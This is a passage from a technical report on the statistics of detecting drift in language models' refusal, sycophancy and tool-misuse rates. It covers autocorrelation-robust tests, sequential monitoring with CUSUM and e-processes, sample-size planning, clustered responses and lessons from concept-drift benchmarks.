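These are worst cases, so a typical monitor won't necessarily raise constant false alarms. But the cases show that "autocorrelation-robust" standard errors protect only against noise that fades quickly compared with the window. Casini and Perron describe trend-break tests designed to be valid in large samples whether the errors are stationary or a random walk. Even these tests cannot show whether a persistent movement came from the model or its users.

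### How drift inflates its own error bars

The opposite mistake is to treat drift as noise. If the analyst estimates ω² from deviations around a constant, a drift of d adds about d²/12 to the autocovariance at every short lag, as the previous section showed. The Newey–West weights, counted on both sides of lag zero, sum to L + 1, so the estimate of ω² rises by nearly (L + 1)d²/12.

With ten lags, a one-point drift raises the estimate from 0.95 to about 1.8. The KPSS statistic then averages roughly 0.5 instead of 0.96, barely above the threshold of 0.463. With 30 lags, the test fails for large drifts. The statistic's numerator and denominator both grow with d², so for a very large straight-line drift it settles at 0.44, and the test misses a drift that anyone could see on a chart.

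Econometricians call this non-monotonic power. Casini and Perron cite simulations by Vogelsang (1999) in which the power of one test for a shift in the mean could fall to zero as the shift grew. In *Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice*, Crainiceanu and Vogelsang (2001) trace much of the problem to data-based rules for weighting distant lags. A large shift resembles strong autocorrelation, so these rules include more lags, which inflates the estimate further. The problem affected several popular tests, including CUSUM, but some fixed settings avoided it.

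Casini and colleagues prove a similar result for a test that compares the accuracy of two forecasts. In their simulations, one forecast's predictor shifted for 21 of the 200 periods evaluated. As the shift grew, the power of tests with standard HAC errors eventually fell toward zero. A test using their preferred estimator, which averages autocovariances calculated in short blocks of time, kept its power.

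The general remedy is to remove the suspected change before measuring the noise. Trend regression does this for a straight-line drift by taking residuals from the fitted line. Sup-F does it for a single step by using the variance within each period, and Casini and Perron report that its power then rises steadily with the size of the break. *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* (2023) instead compares nearby observations. A one-point drift over 90 days adds only 0.011 points per day, so it barely affects the noise estimate. *Prewhitened Long-Run Variance Estimation Robust to Nonstationarity* (2021) filters out short-term autocorrelation before local averaging.

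These methods recover power, but if the user mix changes slowly enough, an estimator that ignores slow movements will leave the resulting variation out of its noise estimate, and the test will then count that variation as a change.

### Fitted models and moving baselines absorb changes

Some monitors fit an autoregression and watch its residuals, hoping to remove ordinary persistence first. Suppose the fitted carry-over share is φ and the true rate then jumps by δ. On the first day, the model has no warning and the residual shifts by the full δ. From the second day on, yesterday's rate already includes the jump, so the prediction rises by φδ and the residual shifts by only

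δ − φδ = (1 − φ)δ

With φ = 0.8, a one-point step changes the first residual by one point and each later one by 0.2 points. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes this pattern in control charts, which factories use to monitor production. The chance of an alarm is high on the first observation after a shift, then drops as the predictions adapt. An operator who misses the shift on the first day has to accumulate many small residuals to detect it.

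The problem is worse if the analyst estimates φ from data that already include the step. Casini and colleagues cite a proof by Perron (1990) that a level shift pushes the estimated coefficient toward one. For independent noise with variance σ² and a step of size d halfway through the window, the estimate is about (d²/4)/(σ² + d²/4). The lasting difference between residuals before and after the step is then

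(1 − φ)d = σ²d / (σ² + d²/4)

In the running example, the lasting change in the residuals is 0.79 points after a one-point step in the refusal rate, 0.97 after a two-point step and 0.66 after a five-point step. The five-point step therefore changes the residuals less in the long run than the one-point step does.

Moving baselines have a similar effect. If a dashboard compares each day with the average of the previous seven, a step disappears from the comparison after a week. A gradual drift never becomes visible, because today's rate differs from the baseline by only four days' worth of drift on average. If the rate drifts by one point over 90 days, that gap stays at 0.04 points however long the drift continues, while the noise in the daily comparison is about 1 point. A fixed baseline lets the difference accumulate, but that difference also includes the effect of any lasting change in the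 users or the judge.

### Assumptions that separate drift from noise

The analyst can estimate the average, the autocorrelation and the long-run variance from a baseline period alone, so that later drift can't distort them. This requires assuming that the model did not change during the baseline. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) calls this the noncontamination assumption and describes it as typical in the literature on sequential monitoring. An operator that hosts the model may have version records to support the assumption, but an outside auditor often has to take it on trust.

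The baseline also has to be long enough to include the confounder's normal ups and downs. Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, give a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information about the average:

T_eff = T / (1 + 2Σρₖ)

where ρₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k. In the example with the confounder, 90 days of measured rates are worth about 34 independent days. For the confounder itself, without sampling noise, they are worth only ten. A long-run variance estimated from so little information can easily be far off. And if the confounder behaves differently after the baseline ends, say because a new group of customers arrives, the estimate no longer applies.

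The other option is to assume a limit on persistence. *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* discusses such a restriction on the errors as a possible way around its negative results. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points and the operator can rule out an autocorrelation above 0.8, the minimum detectable drift over 90 days is at most 1.7 points by exact calculation. Raising the limit to 0.9 increases this bound to 2.1 points. The limit has to come from outside the 90-day series, for example from several years of traffic or knowledge of what changes the user mix, because the series contains little information about slower movements.

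### Testing every day

All the tests so far assume a single analysis on a planned date. An operator who reruns them every morning and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false alarm. Suppose the operator knows the true baseline and compares the average of all data so far with it each day, using a 5% test. With independent noise, the chance of at least one false alarm within 90 days is about 37%, and it approaches 100% as monitoring continues indefinitely.

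Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) dealt with this by making the threshold grow over time. After a clean baseline of T days, the operator keeps adding up the recursive residuals, divided by σ̂√T as before. The alarm sounds when the sum since the end of the baseline exceeds

√(r(ln r − ln α²)), where r = t/T

In this formula, t counts all days including the baseline, and α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) explains that the guarantee holds as the baseline becomes long. *Real-time monitoring with RCA models* (2023) distinguishes such open-ended monitoring from closed-ended monitoring, which stops on a set date and uses a different boundary.

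This method detects changes only after a delay. With a 90-day baseline, independent noise and α = 5%, a one-point step on the first day of monitoring brings the expected sum to the boundary after about 32 days. A gradual drift that reaches one point after 90 days brings it there around day 86. With the ordinary variance, the boundary is valid only for uncorrelated errors. Otto and Breitung show that using a consistent estimate of the long-run variance instead makes it valid for correlated errors. With the harmless confounder, that correction would delay detection of the one-point step from about 32 days to about 90.

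Industrial control charts use a different standard, the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm. For independent daily tests, it is one divided by the daily false-alarm rate, so a 5% test has an average run length of 20 days. A better design is the CUSUM that Page introduced in 1954, which restarts at zero whenever the evidence points the other way:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − b − k)

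With a known baseline b of 5%, an allowance k of half a point and an alarm at 3.9 points, this chart gives one false alarm a year on average if the noise is independent. It detects a one-point step in about eight days. It is so much faster partly because its guarantee against false alarms is weaker, with about a 20% chance of one within 90 days. Positive autocorrelation shortens the time between false alarms because runs of high days become more common.

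Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm without relying on a large sample. Xie recommends this kind of reasoning for language models because people query them repeatedly and use their outputs selectively. The basic tool is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 under the null hypothesis, whenever the operator decides to stop. To test a refusal rate of 5% against 6%, start at 1 and multiply by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 after each refusal and by 0.94/0.95 ≈ 0.989 after each other response. At a true rate of 5%, the expected multiplier is

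0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × (0.94/0.95) = 1

Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the operator can check after every response and stop at any time.

If the rate is 6% from the start, the process typically grows by 64% a day and reaches 20 in about six days. But if the model first refuses at 5% for 30 days, the process falls below one millionth and then needs about 34 days at 6% to reach 20. Averaging 90 such processes, one starting each day, shortens this delay. The average reaches 20 once one of them reaches 1,800, which takes about 15 days at 6%, whenever the step occurs. Gradual drift takes longer to detect, since a process built for a 6% alternative tends to shrink until the true rate passes about 5.5%. If the rate drifts from 5% to 6% over 90 days, it passes that level around day 44.

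An e-process allows dependent responses, but the null hypothesis must hold given everything that has happened so far. In this example, the chance that the next response is a refusal must never exceed 5%. The harmless confounder breaks this condition whenever it pushes the rate above 5%, even though the long-run average is unchanged. An operator could widen the null hypothesis to allow any rate up to 6%, which is two of the confounder's standard deviations above the baseline. The guarantee would then hold as long as the confounder stayed within that range, but the monitor could no longer detect a drift from 5% to 6%.

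## How many responses and how many days are needed

Before collecting any data, an operator can calculate the smallest change a monitor will be able to detect. This depends on the number of responses, the number of days, and how much the measured rate varies for reasons other than the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this kind of planning to language model evaluations, though it has long been routine in other experimental sciences. The simplest case is a step change, which the operator looks for by comparing the rate in one time window with the rate in a later one.

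### Comparing two windows

If each window contains n independent responses, the difference between the two measured rates has a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for this to happen 80% of the time. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

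n = 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Behavior | Change | Responses per window | Days per window at 500 a day | Expected cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5% to 6% | 8,100 | 16 | 410 and 490 |
| Sycophancy | 20% to 23% | 2,900 | 6 | 590 and 680 |
| Tool misuse | 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 47 | 23 and 47 |

Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many responses, because the difference is squared. Detecting a doubling of tool misuse takes the largest sample of the three because so few misuses occur in either window. If the operator has a very long baseline, its noise is negligible and the new window needs only about half as many responses.

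The usual 80% power means missing one real change in five. Kaplan notes that a monitor should aim higher when missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm, and that the minimum detectable drift then grows by 16% for 90% power and 29% for 95%. To keep detecting the same one-point rise in refusals, the operator would need about 10,900 responses per window for 90% power or 13,500 for 95%.

All these figures assume that only changes in the model affect the rate. With the harmless confounder from the earlier examples (standard deviation 0.5 points, day-to-day autocorrelation 0.8), the difference between two adjacent 16-day windows would be statistically significant about 21% of the time even if the model did not change.

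### Rare behaviors

The formula also assumes that the number of cases in a window roughly follows a normal curve. This assumption is reasonable for refusals but fails for tool misuse over short periods. If 0.1% of responses involve misuse, a day of 500 responses will contain none 61% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the normal approximation is also unreliable in less extreme cases. They simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval from the Beta distribution, both of which work when the count is zero. After a day of 500 responses with no misuse, the Wilson interval runs from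 0% to 0.76%, so the true rate could still have risen sevenfold from 0.1%.

The normal approximation can also set alarm thresholds too low. For one day at a known baseline of 0.1%, it puts the upper threshold at 1.9 misuses, so two trigger an alarm. An unchanged model produces two or more on 9% of days, although the upper side of a two-sided 5% test should raise an alarm on only 2.5%.

For two windows of equal size, an exact test avoids the normal approximation. If the rate hasn't changed, each misuse is equally likely to fall in either window. With 3 misuses in the earlier window and 11 in the later one, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.03, while the exact test gives 0.06. The exact test needs slightly more data to reach 80% power, about 25,400 responses per window in the tool misuse example instead of 23,500.

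### A gradual drift

For a drift in a straight line, the operator uses the trend regression from the previous section. Its estimate of the total drift over T days has a standard error of ω√(12/T), where ω² is the long-run variance of the daily errors, so

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 ω √(12/T)

The long-run variance has two parts:

ω² = p(1 − p)/n + V

Here n is the number of responses per day, and V is the long-run variance of whatever else moves the rate. If V is zero, detecting a drift of a given size depends only on the total number of responses. Detecting a gradual one-point rise in refusals takes about 45,000 responses, whether the operator grades 500 a day for 90 days or 1,000 a day for 45. A step of the same size takes only about 16,300 in two windows, because the full change is present from the first day, whereas most of the data on a gradual rise come from days when only part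 of the change has happened.

The number of days matters more if the drift has a fixed speed, because waiting brings both more data and a larger change. Atmospheric scientists plan their measurements on this basis. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) show that the standard error of a trend's estimated speed is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2. In the running example, a drift of one point per 90 days becomes detectable after about 90 days, and a drift at half that speed after about 143. Detecting the slower drift within 90 days would take four times as many responses a day.

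### The floor set by a confounder

Grading more responses reduces p(1 − p)/n but leaves V alone. The harmless confounder has an ordinary variance of 0.25 and an autocorrelation of φ = 0.8, so

V = 0.25 × (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 2.25

Even with unlimited responses per day, ω is still 1.5 points, so the minimum detectable drift over 90 days is 2.8 × 1.5 × √(12/90), or about 1.5 points. The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for a refusal rate near 5%.

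| Responses per day | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | 90 days, with confounder | 180 days, with confounder | 365 days, with confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With the confounder present, an operator who grades 500 responses a day gains more from monitoring for 180 days than from grading every response for 90. The two parts of ω² are equal at about 210 responses a day. Above that number, the confounder contributes most of the noise, so grading more responses helps little.

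These figures come from a large-sample approximation, which is somewhat pessimistic for strongly autocorrelated series. Exact calculation lowers the 90-day floor from 1.5 points to 1.4. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) checked a similar approximation used for ozone trends. That approximation was off by as much as 17% at an autocorrelation of 0.8, though by less in longer series, and was very accurate at 0.6 or below.

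The floor applies to a monitor whose only information about the confounder is how it usually behaves. Measuring the user mix and adjusting for it would lower V, as would switching to a fixed probe set.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size from the previous section expresses the same limit as a count of independent days. If the autocorrelation at lag k is φᵏ, its formula simplifies to

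T_eff = T(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

For the confounder alone, this gives the ten days mentioned earlier. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) uses nearly the same expression to test trends, but subtracts 2 and replaces φ with the measured autocorrelation at a lag of one day.

That shortcut overestimates the number of effective days for a behavior monitor. The measured refusal rate is the confounder plus sampling noise. The noise lowers the one-day autocorrelation from 0.8 to 0.17, but the confounder still fades just as slowly. Putting 0.17 into the formula gives about 64 effective days instead of the correct 34, and a trend test using it would raise false alarms about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The operator can avoid this by adding up the autocorrelations over many lags or by fitting a model that treats sampling noise separately. The second option is easy here because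 the binomial formula gives the size of the noise.

Even with the right formula, a short pilot gives only a rough estimate of how long monitoring must run. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of an ozone record from Tateno, Japan, whose estimated autocorrelation of 0.32 implied that detecting a trend would take about 14 years. If that estimate had come from two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for the required time would have run from 9 to 20 years. By the same formula, an operator who could observe the confounder directly for 90 days would still know the required monitoring period only to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

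### Responses that come in clusters

Responses graded on the same day can also depend on each other. Six paraphrases of one question tend to get the same treatment, as do several turns of one conversation or several requests from one user. Suppose m responses in a cluster each have variance p(1 − p), and any two have correlation ρ. Their average then has variance

p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to correct for interviewing several people from the same household or village. If 500 responses come from 50 users with ten each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 500 responses give as much information as about 263 independent ones. The minimum detectable drift over 90 days without the confounder rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points. Grading more responses from the same 50 users cannot raise the effective number above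 50/0.1, or 500. Responses from a user who stays for several weeks are also correlated across days, and that correlation belongs in V.

ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two benchmarks and found that it was about 0.74 among math problems made by changing the details of a common template and about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. A score on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals had the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

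The design effect predicted most of this loss. With ρ estimated from other questions, it implied that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, and the measured factor was 3.5. The gap arose because the 100-template sample included a large share of the available templates, which made it unusually stable. Once Qiu accounted for this, the prediction was almost exact. A monitor that draws on a small pool of prompts needs the same correction.

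An operator who already has the data can calculate a clustered standard error, which adds the products of residuals within each cluster to the usual variance. In Miller's examples, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on one reading test and 3.05 times on another. This method needs many clusters, though. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also miss their stated coverage in small samples. With only a handful of clusters, an estimate of ρ from earlier data is safer.

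Judges can also be clustered, meaning that their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 items for whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, which reduced the equivalent number of independent judges to 1.9.

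Collecting more responses doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed 141 safety ratings with three judges and attributed 44% of the variance in the average to differences between the judges. Messing also used a data set of votes on which of two chatbots answered better to calculate ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that judge's average. Two auditors who use different judges can't settle a disagreement about the refusal rate by collecting more data. The choice of judge matters less for detecting drift, as long as the operator keeps the same judge throughout.

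### Asking the same prompts again

Two windows of live traffic contain different prompts, which adds noise to the difference between them. Asking the same prompts in each window removes that noise. On the earlier probe set, where only 50 of the 500 prompts get varying answers, this reduces the average variance of a label from 0.0475 to 0.025. Detecting a one-point change between two windows then takes about 3,900 responses per window instead of 8,100. For a gradual drift over 90 days, the minimum detectable drift falls from 1.0 to about 0.7 points.

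Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact version of McNemar's test for this comparison. It ignores every prompt on which the two versions get the same label and counts only the flips. If the model hasn't changed overall, flips in each direction are equally likely. The variance of the difference is then f/N, where f is the share of prompts that flip and N is the number of prompts, so the sample size for a change δ is roughly

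N = 7.84 f/δ²

When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged small Llama model at temperature 0, or served it with different software or hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its labels changed, but the net change in accuracy was never significant. When they stored some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision, its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points on about 25,000 questions. A paired test detected this drop easily, with a standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the two runs as independent would have raised the standard error to about 0.44 points, and the drop would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

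Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score, so pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise further, because randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Wang measured only whether answers were correct, so the gains may differ for refusals or flattery.

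Miller's sample-size formula shows how far averaging can go. In slightly simplified notation, with K answers per prompt from each version,

N = 7.84 (D + S/K)/δ²

where S is the combined variance of the two versions' answers to a given prompt, and D is how much the true change varies from prompt to prompt. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because D remains.

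Whether to include D depends on what the operator wants to know. NIST's *New Report* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent, and finds that simple intervals are much too wide for the fixed set. An auditor needs D to make a claim about refusals in general, but can drop it when asking only whether the model changed on these 500 prompts. In that case, repeated answers are as useful as new prompts.

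The number of repeats a monitor needs depends on what is being compared. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied how often models recommend brands and found that one or two answers per prompt were enough to reliably distinguish 250 different questions, but five were far too few to distinguish five versions of a single question. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier set of fixed recommendations and now sets the number from a pilot. The data come from one commercial application, and the author has ties to a company that sells this kind of audit, but the dependence on what is being compared also follows from the formula above.

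Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing prompts that never flip, since they cost money and add no signal. On one test of 12,032 questions, they dropped 5,604 that the original model had answered consistently ten times, and still kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two altered versions. This suits a check for small accuracy losses but is riskier for safety monitoring, where a new failure may matter most on prompts the model has always refused.

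### Watching many behaviors

A monitor that tracks 10 behaviors, with a separate test at the 5% level for each, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed, if the tests are independent. With 20 behaviors the chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5% even if the behaviors are correlated.

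With the correction, the number of responses needed grows much more slowly than the number of behaviors monitored. For ten behaviors, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, so the minimum detectable drift grows from 2.8 to 3.65 standard errors. The operator needs 70% more responses to detect the same change, for a total of about 13,800 per window when the change is a one-point rise in refusals. For 20 behaviors, the increase is 90%.

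Averaging all behaviors into one score avoids the Bonferroni correction but can hide drift. If one of ten equally noisy and independent behaviors changes, the average moves by only a tenth as much, while its noise falls by a factor of √10. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of about 3.2, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni. In an early trial by Kaplan, an overall score across seven traits did not move even though some traits had clearly shifted. The average is better only when most behaviors move together.

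Kübler and colleagues run three tests. One pools all the flips, another uses the largest decline, and Fisher's method combines the separate p-values. In their simulations, the pooled test worked better when every task got slightly worse, and the largest-decline test worked better when only one did. Raising an alarm if any of the three rejects at 5% could produce a false alarm rate of up to 15%, although the simulated rate was lower. Fisher's method assumes the tasks are independent, which is doubtful if a monitor scores refusal and flattery on the same responses. An operator who cares most about one behavior can choose a separate test for it in advance.

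### Reporting what a null result could have missed

Before the data arrive, the minimum detectable drift shows how large a change the monitor could miss. Afterward, the confidence interval is more useful because it uses the change the monitor measured. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The interval is 90% because a claim of equivalence involves two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

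Suppose the trend regression estimates a rise of 0.3 points over 90 days, with a standard error of 0.36. The 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9 points, so the equivalence bound is ±0.9. The operator can report that it detected no drift and that the data rule out a drift of more than 0.9 points in either direction. If the harmless confounder is present, the correct standard error is 0.65 and the bound widens to ±1.4, so the operator also has to report what it assumed about slow changes in the users and the judge.

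An operator who wants to certify stability needs about 98 days at 500 responses a day, without the confounder, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point drift when the model is unchanged. That is slightly longer than the 90 days needed to detect such a drift. With the confounder, ruling it out takes most of a year.

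## Past uses of these tests on machine learning metrics

Researchers have applied time-series tests to machine learning since at least 2004, mostly to forecasts and classifier errors. Work on language models is recent and mostly uses relatives of CUSUM. The older studies are still relevant to monitoring behavior because they include a well-documented case in which autocorrelated data misled researchers about how well their drift detectors worked.

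### Portmanteau tests on forecasts and synthetic data

Machine learning researchers, like econometricians, usually use the Ljung–Box test to check forecasting models. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) uses machine learning to estimate Singapore's GDP growth before the official figures come out. The thesis combines the best models in three ways and applies the Ljung–Box test to the residuals of each combination. The combined forecasts cover only 26 quarters, so each measured autocorrelation has a chance error of about 0.19, and the test could detect only strong autocorrelation.

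Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, used a Ljung–Box test with ten lags to confirm that artificial data depended on its own past values. The data came from a generator they built to produce known drift, which computes each variable from its causes plus noise. The researchers wanted to reject the null hypothesis because the generator is supposed to imitate real streams.

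Barboza and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change that a monitor needs to tell apart, although neither study tests a deployed model for drift. In "target drift", the process that produces the outcome changes, while in "confounder drift", only an outside influence changes. Their example is a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If severity shifts over time, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before. When nobody records severity, observational data alone cannot show that the treatment's effect stayed the same. Similarly, an operator who doesn't record what users ask for cannot tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model's behavior stayed the same.

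### Drift detectors on classifier errors

Machine learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Detectors for it usually take in a stream of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each wrong prediction, so the data have the same form as refusal labels. Three detectors are especially common:

- DDM tracks the error rate p since its last restart and the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of predictions. It raises an alarm when p + s reaches pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ, where pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ are the values at the point where p + s was lowest.
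- Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, adds up how far each value lies from the running average, less a small tolerance. It raises an alarm when the sum moves too far from its previous extreme.
- ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

All three detectors test for a change in an average, not for leftover autocorrelation. Researchers often judged them indirectly, by attaching the detector to a classifier, retraining the classifier on recent data after every alarm, and taking higher accuracy as a sign of better detection.

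### How autocorrelated labels misled the comparisons

These comparisons often used the Electricity data set, which contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the power market in New South Wales, Australia, between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down compared with its average over the previous 24 hours. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that repeating the last label is right 85% of the time. The label is "down" in 58% of records, so if the labels were independent, this rule would be right only 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, of the time.

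Žliobaitė then tried a detector that raised alarms at random, paired with a classifier that ignored the inputs and predicted whichever label had been most common since the last alarm. The classifier was right 58% of the time with no alarms and 85% of the time with an alarm after every record. In between, accuracy rose with the number of false alarms. Each alarm made the classifier discard older data, which brought it closer to repeating the latest label. A detector prone to false alarms could therefore look better than one that found real changes.

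By late 2013, researchers had used the Electricity dataset in more than 70 experiments. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) found that only six of 18 published accuracies on it beat the rule of repeating the last label. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reports a clear gain in accuracy on Electricity from adding a control chart, but leaves open whether the chart was finding abrupt changes or accumulated gradual drift. Žliobaitė's experiment suggests a third possibility, that some of the restarts helped without any drift.

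Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for this:

κ = (p − pₚₑᵣ) / (1 − pₚₑᵣ)

Here p is the classifier's accuracy and pₚₑᵣ is the accuracy of repeating the last label. In Žliobaitė's tests on Electricity, a classifier with DDM reached 82.7% accuracy. Always guessing "down" scores 58%, but repeating the last label scores 85.3%, so the classifier's κ is (0.827 − 0.853)/0.147, or about −0.18.

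Later papers took up the criticism. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) shows that a "detector" that detects nothing can still improve a classifier, and recommends against evaluating detectors only by how much they improve one. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) doesn't rank detectors on accuracy alone, because the records depend on one another and nobody knows when the real drifts happened. *AIBL* (2026) still uses Electricity, but only to measure prediction, and doesn't report how fast the method recovers from unmarked drifts.

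The same problem can arise when monitoring a language model's behavior. Suppose an operator resets the baseline after each alarm and judges the alarms by how well the new baseline predicts the next day's refusal rate. If the mix of users changes slowly, a recent baseline predicts better than an old one even when the model hasn't changed, so false alarms would appear to help.

### When the errors themselves are autocorrelated

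Autocorrelated labels can also make the detectors' statistics unreliable. Žliobaitė and colleagues prove that a classifier's errors are independent if the records are independent, if the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on either label, or in a special case where two effects cancel. Otherwise the errors tend to come in runs.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of the "up" records in Electricity and 10% of the "down" records, for an overall error rate of 18.4%. The labels have an autocorrelation of about 0.69 from one half-hour to the next, which gives the errors an autocorrelation of only 0.045. If the errors' autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor with each further half-hour, their long-run variance is 1.29 times their ordinary variance. A nominal 5% test that ignored the autocorrelation would raise false alarms about 8% of the time.

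That is a modest problem, and Žliobaitė and colleagues report little effect in practice, especially with 50 or more observations. But the effect grows as the labels become more autocorrelated. At an autocorrelation of 0.99, the long-run variance would be about 14 times the ordinary variance. A language model that refuses 30% of one kind of request and 10% of another would have the same problem if the mix of requests shifted slowly.

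Records can be correlated even if none directly affects another. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that recognize what people are doing. If one person is eating, it may be lunchtime, so other people are more likely to be eating too. A school holiday could similarly make the requests of thousands of unrelated users correlated.

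Drift can also cause the dependence. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues that drift makes a data stream a time series. In one of its examples, the correct classification rule changes at a constant speed while the classifier keeps learning, and the error rate falls because the classifier is catching up. Someone who saw only the error rate might conclude that things were improving, even though the drift had never stopped.

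*A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) argues that defining "no drift" as stationarity doesn't suit dependent data. The very persistent confounder from the earlier discussion of trends is an example, since it is stationary but can look like drift over 90 days.

### Detectors on data with known changes

To avoid the problems with the Electricity data set, Souza and colleagues recorded insects with an optical sensor under controlled conditions, which gave them 11 data sets with known changes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) combined insect data with synthetic streams and compared ten detectors on 16 data sets. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. All ran with default settings, so tuning might improve the results.

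The results also depended heavily on which classifier supplied the errors. The table shows results on one synthetic stream with gradual drift. Each cell gives the share of drifts the detector missed, followed by the average number of records between false alarms.

| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Hoeffding adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 40%; 9,728 | 20%; 6,846 | 30%; 4,365 |
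| CUSUM | 60%; 91,195 | 40%; 70,801 | 30%; 28,891 |
| DDM | 70%; 238,456 | 40%; 1,408 | 80%; 23,130 |

DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with one classifier as with another on the same data, so an operator can't assume that a detector's false-alarm rate on a benchmark will hold for refusal labels. Iovine and colleagues also count only worsening performance as drift. That makes sense for errors, but a refusal rate can go wrong in either direction, since a fall may mean that the model has started helping with dangerous requests.

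### Clinical prediction models

Hospitals have a similar monitoring problem with models that predict a patient's risk, because the patients keep changing. A control chart for such a model can subtract the predicted risk p̂ from each outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and add up the differences. This is a simple score-based CUSUM. The score is the slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how much better the data would fit if the model's predictions shifted slightly. If the true log-odds of the event are α plus the predicted log-odds, the score for one patient at α = 0 is

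y − p̂

The sum stays near zero as long as the predictions are right on average. If sicker patients arrive, both y and p̂ go up, so the change in patient mix alone doesn't cause an alarm. This works only if the model predicts correctly for the new patients too.

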